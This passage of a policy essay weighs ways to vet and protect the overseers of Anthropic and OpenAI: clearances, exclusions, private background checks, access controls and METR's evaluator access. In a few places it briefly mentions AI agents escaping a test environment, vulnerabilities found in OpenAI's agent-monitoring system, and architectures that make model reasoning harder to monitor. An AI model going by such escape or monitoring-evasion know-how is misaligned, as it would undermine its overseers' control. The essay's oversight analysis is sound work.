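Some American nonprofits are more like the Trust, because people with no financial stake oversee their classified work. RAND and MITRE run research centres for the government, and In-Q-Tel invests in technology companies on behalf of intelligence agencies. Part 117 counts a nonprofit's board of trustees as its governing board, so it treats trustees much like a company's directors.

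These organisations are imperfect models for an AI company, though, because they exist largely to serve the government. If an agency wanted to influence RAND, it could cut RAND's research budget far more easily than it could revoke the trustees' clearances one by one.

The University of California is a better comparison because most of its work has nothing to do with national security. Its policy limits what a chair without a clearance may decide, but it seems mainly meant for people waiting for one. It doesn't settle what would happen to a chair whom the government had permanently refused.

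### Which safeguards would help?

If a government agency sponsored a trustee's clearance, the company would lose most of its hold over her. Agencies can already clear people directly, outside Part 117. Anthropic's security officer would then have no questionnaire to check and no duty under Part 117 to report on the trustee. But the trustee would depend more on the government, so the choice of agency would matter. The Defense Department would be a poor choice for a company that was arguing with it over a contract. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models, so it has a reason to talk to overseers, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the export order against Anthropic in June. No rule requires a more neutral agency to sponsor her.

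If the company did sponsor a trustee or director for a clearance, it could require its independent directors to consent to the choice of security officer, as foreign-owned contractors do. Part 117 requires the senior management official to appoint the officer, but the board can still insist that he get their consent first. The company could also send the independent directors any report about a trustee or director when it sends the report to DCSA. They shouldn't be able to block the report, but they would notice if managers found problems only with overseers who disagreed with them.

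The most valuable safeguard is probably a rule that overseers keep their seats if they lose their clearances. The government could then cut off a trustee's access to classified information, but it couldn't take away her vote. Part 117 doesn't generally make an overseer's seat depend on a clearance, so Anthropic and OpenAI could write this rule into their governing documents themselves.

It would be harder to protect someone whose clearance the company needs, such as the chair of its board. If DCSA withdraws that person's temporary eligibility, the company has to remove them from the post that requires a clearance or lose any temporary facility clearance it holds. A chair could step down and stay on as an ordinary director, provided DCSA accepted an exclusion. Companies can limit the problem by having as few posts as possible that require a clearance.

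Exclusion is therefore the fallback, and Part 117 already allows both permanent and temporary exclusion. A temporary exclusion is easier to sign honestly, because it omits the statement that the person is in no position to harm classified contracts. The company can use it when circumstances change and someone is waiting for a final decision, so it might cover a director whose clearance DCSA had suspended. After a final revocation, the company would need a permanent exclusion. DCSA would then have to accept that someone it had just judged too risky to trust with classified information was in no position to harm classified contracts. It might well refuse, especially for a member of OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt the release of a model.

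Deadlines would help against deliberate delay, but the existing ones bind applicants much more firmly than the government. A 2004 law set a goal of deciding 90% of clearance applications within an average of 60 days, "to the extent practical", but applicants gain nothing if agencies miss it. Realistically, only Congress could change this, but a company could set a deadline for itself. For example, if a trustee's clearance hadn't been granted or restored within 60 days, the company would have to give the Trust an unclassified account of the matters she was missing, after someone qualified had checked it for classified information.

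Appeals already exist, but they are slow and the executive branch decides them. The company could promise in writing not to withdraw its sponsorship while a trustee's appeal was under way, which would close the gap in the Defense Department's directive. It could also pay for her lawyer, on terms that barred it from choosing the lawyer or directing the case. A right of appeal to someone outside the executive branch would be a much stronger protection. *Egan* leaves room for Congress to create that right, but neither company can create it by contract.

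The Trust would be safer with two or three cleared members than with one. If only one trustee could read classified reports, the government could cut off the whole Trust by suspending her clearance. With three cleared trustees, it would have to suspend them all or leave one who could ask why a colleague had lost access. This wouldn't stop a president willing to revoke clearances openly, as the order against Zaid and the others showed, but it would make a revocation much harder to hide.

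## Could the two bodies screen their own members without the government?

The OpenAI Foundation and the Trust could screen their own members. A federal clearance wouldn't cover most of what those members handle, such as model designs, weaknesses in a company's defences, incident reports and release plans. But a private investigator can learn little about hidden ties to a foreign intelligence service. Limits on what members can open, where, and on which device would probably protect these secrets better than any judgement of character.

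Some secrets would do more harm than others if they leaked. A rival could copy a model's design, while an attacker could use a report on how AI agents escaped a test environment to look for the same gap. Release plans will become more sensitive once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, because a trustee who tipped off an investor could be breaking insider trading law.

Attackers can also use one person's account to get into an organization's internal systems. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts with the help of an Anthropic model, according to NDTV. From there they got into some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its shared code repository. A director's account could be just as useful to an attacker if it gave access to the same systems.

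### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October, federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers, a 35-year-old Saudi national. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, an offense that carries up to five years in prison.

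The criminal complaint alleges that the employee was near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then added a camera, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. Staff also found a similar recorder in an unattended bag with his wallet and identification. Meetings in the room often covered the company's product plans, research and dealings with government, according to the complaint as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026).

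He was also in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to a court filing reported by NDTV. But the reported charge is interception, not spying for a foreign government or stealing trade secrets, and the complaint doesn't explain why he wanted the recordings. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

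Nothing public connects the room with the Foundation's board, but the subjects discussed in the room are close to what the board's safety committee reviews. If the allegations are true, someone who already worked inside OpenAI thought recording its leaders' conversations was worth the risk.

The engineer had been at OpenAI for about a year, so any check the company made when it hired him didn't prevent the alleged crime, and somebody had to find the device. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it would sweep its offices for hidden devices (NBC Los Angeles, *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*). Office sweeps protect a meeting regardless of who attends, but they don't cover the hotel room of a trustee who joins by video.

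### What the two bodies say about choosing members

Neither body has published anything about running security or background checks on its members.

Anthropic said in 2023 that its board chose the first trustees through interviews, looking for thoughtfulness, "strong character" and an understanding of AI's risks. The trustees now choose their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of Richard Fontaine's appointment, so the company has a say in who joins the Trust but no formal vote. The trust agreement could contain a screening rule that outsiders don't know about, because the agreement isn't public and the Trust doesn't have to make public filings (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

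At least one trustee, Jason Matheny, left the Trust because of a potential conflict of interest, or the appearance of one, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The rule that trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic doesn't cover the prospect of a job there. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026, seven months after joining, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that he did anything improper as a trustee. Still, an overseer who hopes to work for the company has a reason to please its managers. A waiting period of a year or two between the roles would reduce that temptation.

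Stubbs filled one of the two vacant seats in October. He is a member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence. Its members commonly hold clearances, so he may already have passed government vetting, but Kahn doesn't report whether he has a clearance or whether the Trust asked.

The published rules for OpenAI's directors deal with conflicts of interest and independence, not security. A good conflicts questionnaire would need to cover cases like Paul Christiano's. As a former Anthropic trustee, he may know things about Anthropic that he isn't free to share. OpenAI should ask him which subjects he has to avoid, but not what he knows about them.

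### Questionnaires for a stock-market listing

Going public adds some screening. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Federal securities rules require a company to describe its directors' business experience over the past five years and disclose certain bankruptcies, criminal convictions and securities violations from the past ten. It must also disclose many large transactions with directors and their families. Lawyers normally collect this information with a long questionnaire, so Anthropic's directors have almost certainly completed one.

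The trustees aren't directors, so they may not have had to make the same disclosures as directors. Securities rules require some disclosures for people who control a newly public company, and the Trust might count as one. A careful lawyer would probably have sent the trustees a questionnaire too. If OpenAI Group goes public, Zico Kolter and Christiano would be in a similar position, because they sit only on the Foundation's board.

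These questionnaires are designed to protect investors. They would probably reveal a bankruptcy or a business deal with the company, but they don't normally cover foreign travel or friendships with foreign officials. They also depend largely on honest answers, which is a serious weakness if the concern is that someone is hiding something.

### How other mission-driven bodies screen people

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, is a useful model because it screens people from all over the world. A nominating committee drawn from different parts of the internet community chooses eight of ICANN's directors. An outside firm checks the backgrounds of leading candidates, including criminal records, finances and lawsuits, and the committee receives the results in confidence. ICANN's bylaws require directors from different regions and bar serving government officials,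 so they exclude candidates for their obligations to a government, not for their nationality.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, lets volunteers vote on some of its board seats. Candidates must confirm their identity and accept a background check that the foundation arranges. Voters don't see the results, and the existing board makes the formal appointment. This protects candidates' privacy, but voters have to trust the board if it turns someone down.

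A check also leaves the board to judge how much a fact matters. In January 2016 Wikimedia's board appointed a former Google executive who had been involved in Google's agreements with rivals not to recruit each other's staff. News reports had already covered his role. Volunteers protested, and he stepped down within weeks.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is closer to the two bodies' work because AI companies give it access to unreleased models. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), it runs background and reference checks when it hires people and trains each new employee individually, using mock questioning to practise handling sensitive topics. That training might be more useful to a trustee than the background check, because someone like Ben Bernanke meets many investors who would want to know when Anthropic's next model is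 coming.

For the Trust, the ICANN approach seems best. The trustees would hire the outside firm and receive its report, and Anthropic would learn only whether they had appointed the person. If Anthropic hired the firm and read the report, it would gain private information about someone who is supposed to oversee it. At OpenAI, a few directors who aren't in management could hire the firm and receive its report, without Sam Altman's involvement.

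### Legal limits

A private check needs the candidate's cooperation. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a background report must tell the person in writing and get their written permission. If it plans to reject them because of the report, it must first give them a copy so they can dispute mistakes. The Federal Trade Commission's staff have said that these rules can cover volunteers at a nonprofit, though courts have disagreed about people who aren't formally employees. Both bodies would be wise to follow the rules anyway, since doing so takes little effort.

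The same law stops reporting firms from including most arrests and civil judgments more than seven years old, unless the job pays at least $75,000 a year. An unpaid trustee would therefore get more protection than a well-paid engineer. Federal law sets no time limit on reporting criminal convictions, but California generally keeps them out of these reports after seven years. Another federal law stops most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests.

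Discrimination law poses a bigger risk if the screening is meant to catch foreign spies. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from rejecting people because of their national origin. It may not cover outside directors or trustees, who often aren't employees. But section 1981, an older civil-rights law, bans racial discrimination in many kinds of contracts, and the Supreme Court has held that this includes discrimination based on ancestry. Title VII has an exception for jobs with security requirements under a federal statute or executive order, but a policy the Trust adopted on its own wouldn't qualify.

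Rejecting everyone with relatives in China would be legally risky and unfair to nearly all of them. A better approach is to ask every candidate, wherever they were born, the same questions about money from foreign governments, official positions and promises of future work. The company should also ask every candidate the same questions about their status under the export rules, and use those answers only for licensing.

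### What a private check misses

A private firm can search court records, company registries, news reports and social media, and can call a candidate's former colleagues. It may be better than a government investigator at tracing business interests, which could matter more for people like OpenAI's directors. But it can't search intelligence files or ask an allied spy agency about a candidate's friend, so a foreign agent with a real career and no criminal record would probably pass.

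False alarms are also a problem because real agents are rare. Suppose one candidate in 500 had a secret tie to a foreign government, and a private check flagged 30% of such candidates and 5% of everyone else. These figures are invented and may well overstate the check's accuracy. Out of 10,000 candidates, the check would flag 6 of the 20 with secret ties and 499 innocent people, so only about one flag in 84 would be right. A worrying result should therefore lead to a conversation and more research, not an automatic rejection.

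Private checks also go out of date, because a report describes a person at one moment, whereas the government's vetting is continuous. The Trust could ask trustees to update their answers whenever they stand for re-election, and the Foundation could ask directors to do so on a chosen date each year.

Despite these weaknesses, both bodies should probably do some private screening. It would catch a false CV, an undisclosed business partner or a debt that someone could exploit. But it wouldn't justify giving anyone unrestricted access.

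### Controls that don't depend on judging character

Most leaks don't require a spy, and a completely loyal trustee could cause one by mistake. METR warns its staff about sensitive names in calendar entries, which can appear on the displays outside meeting rooms, and about rooms with poor soundproofing. Even saying "we don't have access to that model" can reveal something, because a listener may notice when the answer changes.

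METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know its details, and they refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff can reach most services only from approved devices, and METR controls which programs can run on its computers. Anthropic has announced similar limits for its employees, with permissions for each role and "multiple clearance levels", according to NBC Los Angeles. These are company levels, separate from government clearances.

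For part-time overseers, the practical version could be fairly simple:

- A reading room for the most sensitive papers, such as a full list of security weaknesses. Members would read them on a company screen and take no copies away.
- A separate laptop for everything else, so that the papers don't end up in the email account of a member's bank or charity.
- A short briefing before trips to countries where spying is a particular risk, and a clean loan laptop for the journey.
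- Different levels of access for different jobs. Someone checking whether a model is safe to release needs the test results, but rarely needs the code.

The hypothetical trustee who makes eight foreign trips a year for her charity could follow all of this without filling in a government form. The main drawback for her would be inconvenience, since she might have to fly to San Francisco to read a document.

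The arrangement could also make a trustee less independent if Anthropic ran it. Whoever manages a laptop can often see what its user does, and a reading-room log shows what the trustees are worried about. An OpenAI director preparing a complaint about Altman, as Ilya Sutskever did in 2023, wouldn't want Altman's staff to know that she had asked for records of the safety reviews. An outside provider could manage the devices and keep the logs, which the company could ask to see when it had evidence of a leak.

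Specialists face these threats too. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key for public AI models and spent a large amount of its credits, according to METR (2026). In May, they probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR called both incidents near-misses. A trustee who kept Anthropic's incident reports in a personal email account would be a much easier target.

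### METR's access to Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. They have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the internal design, or architecture, of models. Anthropic told its staff to share other information with METR but said architectures had a high risk of leaking, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

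Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest of three levels, so it does only narrow investigations and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR learned a lot under these limits. On 5 November it published the results of an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR could describe three recent unreleased models and say when their training finished, although Anthropic gave it only codenames for them. Trustees who want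 to know how fast the risks are growing could learn most of what they need from a report like this without seeing a model's design.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk "were redacted" from the published version. The trustees could use their contractual right to request information and ask to read the full report in a reading room. Kolter's committee could make the same request at OpenAI, where a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*, and OpenAI redacted some of what METR could publish.

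Keeping designs off limits can prevent overseers from learning about safety problems in the designs themselves. Many current models write out their reasoning in words that people can check. Some researchers at OpenAI worried that new architectures would make models more capable but harder to monitor. An overseer who can't see designs might never learn that a company was considering such an architecture. The company could solve much of this problem by telling overseers, in plain language, whether people will still be able to read a new model's reasoning, without explaining how the model works.

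Overseers also need a safe way to talk to staff. Three of the OpenAI researchers who had raised these worries lost their jobs in September after the company investigated a leak. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but the researchers denied sharing confidential information outside the company. Part of the dispute was about disappearing messages to an outside researcher on Signal, a messaging app. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, said colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. A written rule naming a secure channel to directors or trustees would protect employees who used it and leave the company with fewer secret conversations to worry about.

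METR's arrangement works best as a source of evidence for overseers, who could then concentrate on deciding how to respond. It isn't a perfect model for the two bodies themselves. METR's staff are technical specialists, and a trustee who works a day or two a month couldn't do an 11-week investigation. Anthropic also chose METR, whereas the trustees are supposed to be able to ask questions the company would rather avoid.

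### The four approaches compared

An organisation can combine these approaches, and OpenAI might have to because of its military work. The table covers the case where neither company requires a clearance for a seat on its body.

| Approach | What information it protects | Who can block a member | Can non-citizens serve? | What the member can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government clearance | Classified information | The government can refuse or revoke access, but not take away the seat | Yes, but they almost never qualify for a clearance | Classified information they need to know, plus the company secrets their role allows |
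| Exclusion | Classified information | Nobody blocks the seat, but the government may reject the exclusion of someone with too much power over classified work | Yes, though their votes may raise questions of foreign influence | The company secrets their role allows, but nothing classified |
| Private screening | Mainly company secrets, by keeping out people who seem risky | The existing members, if they control the process | Yes, if every candidate faces the same questions | The company secrets their role allows, since passing adds no right to information |
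| Access controls | Company secrets, including from honest mistakes | Nobody blocks the seat, but whoever sets the access levels can withhold documents | Yes, though some technology may need an export licence | Whatever their level includes, such as test results and incident reports but perhaps not model designs |
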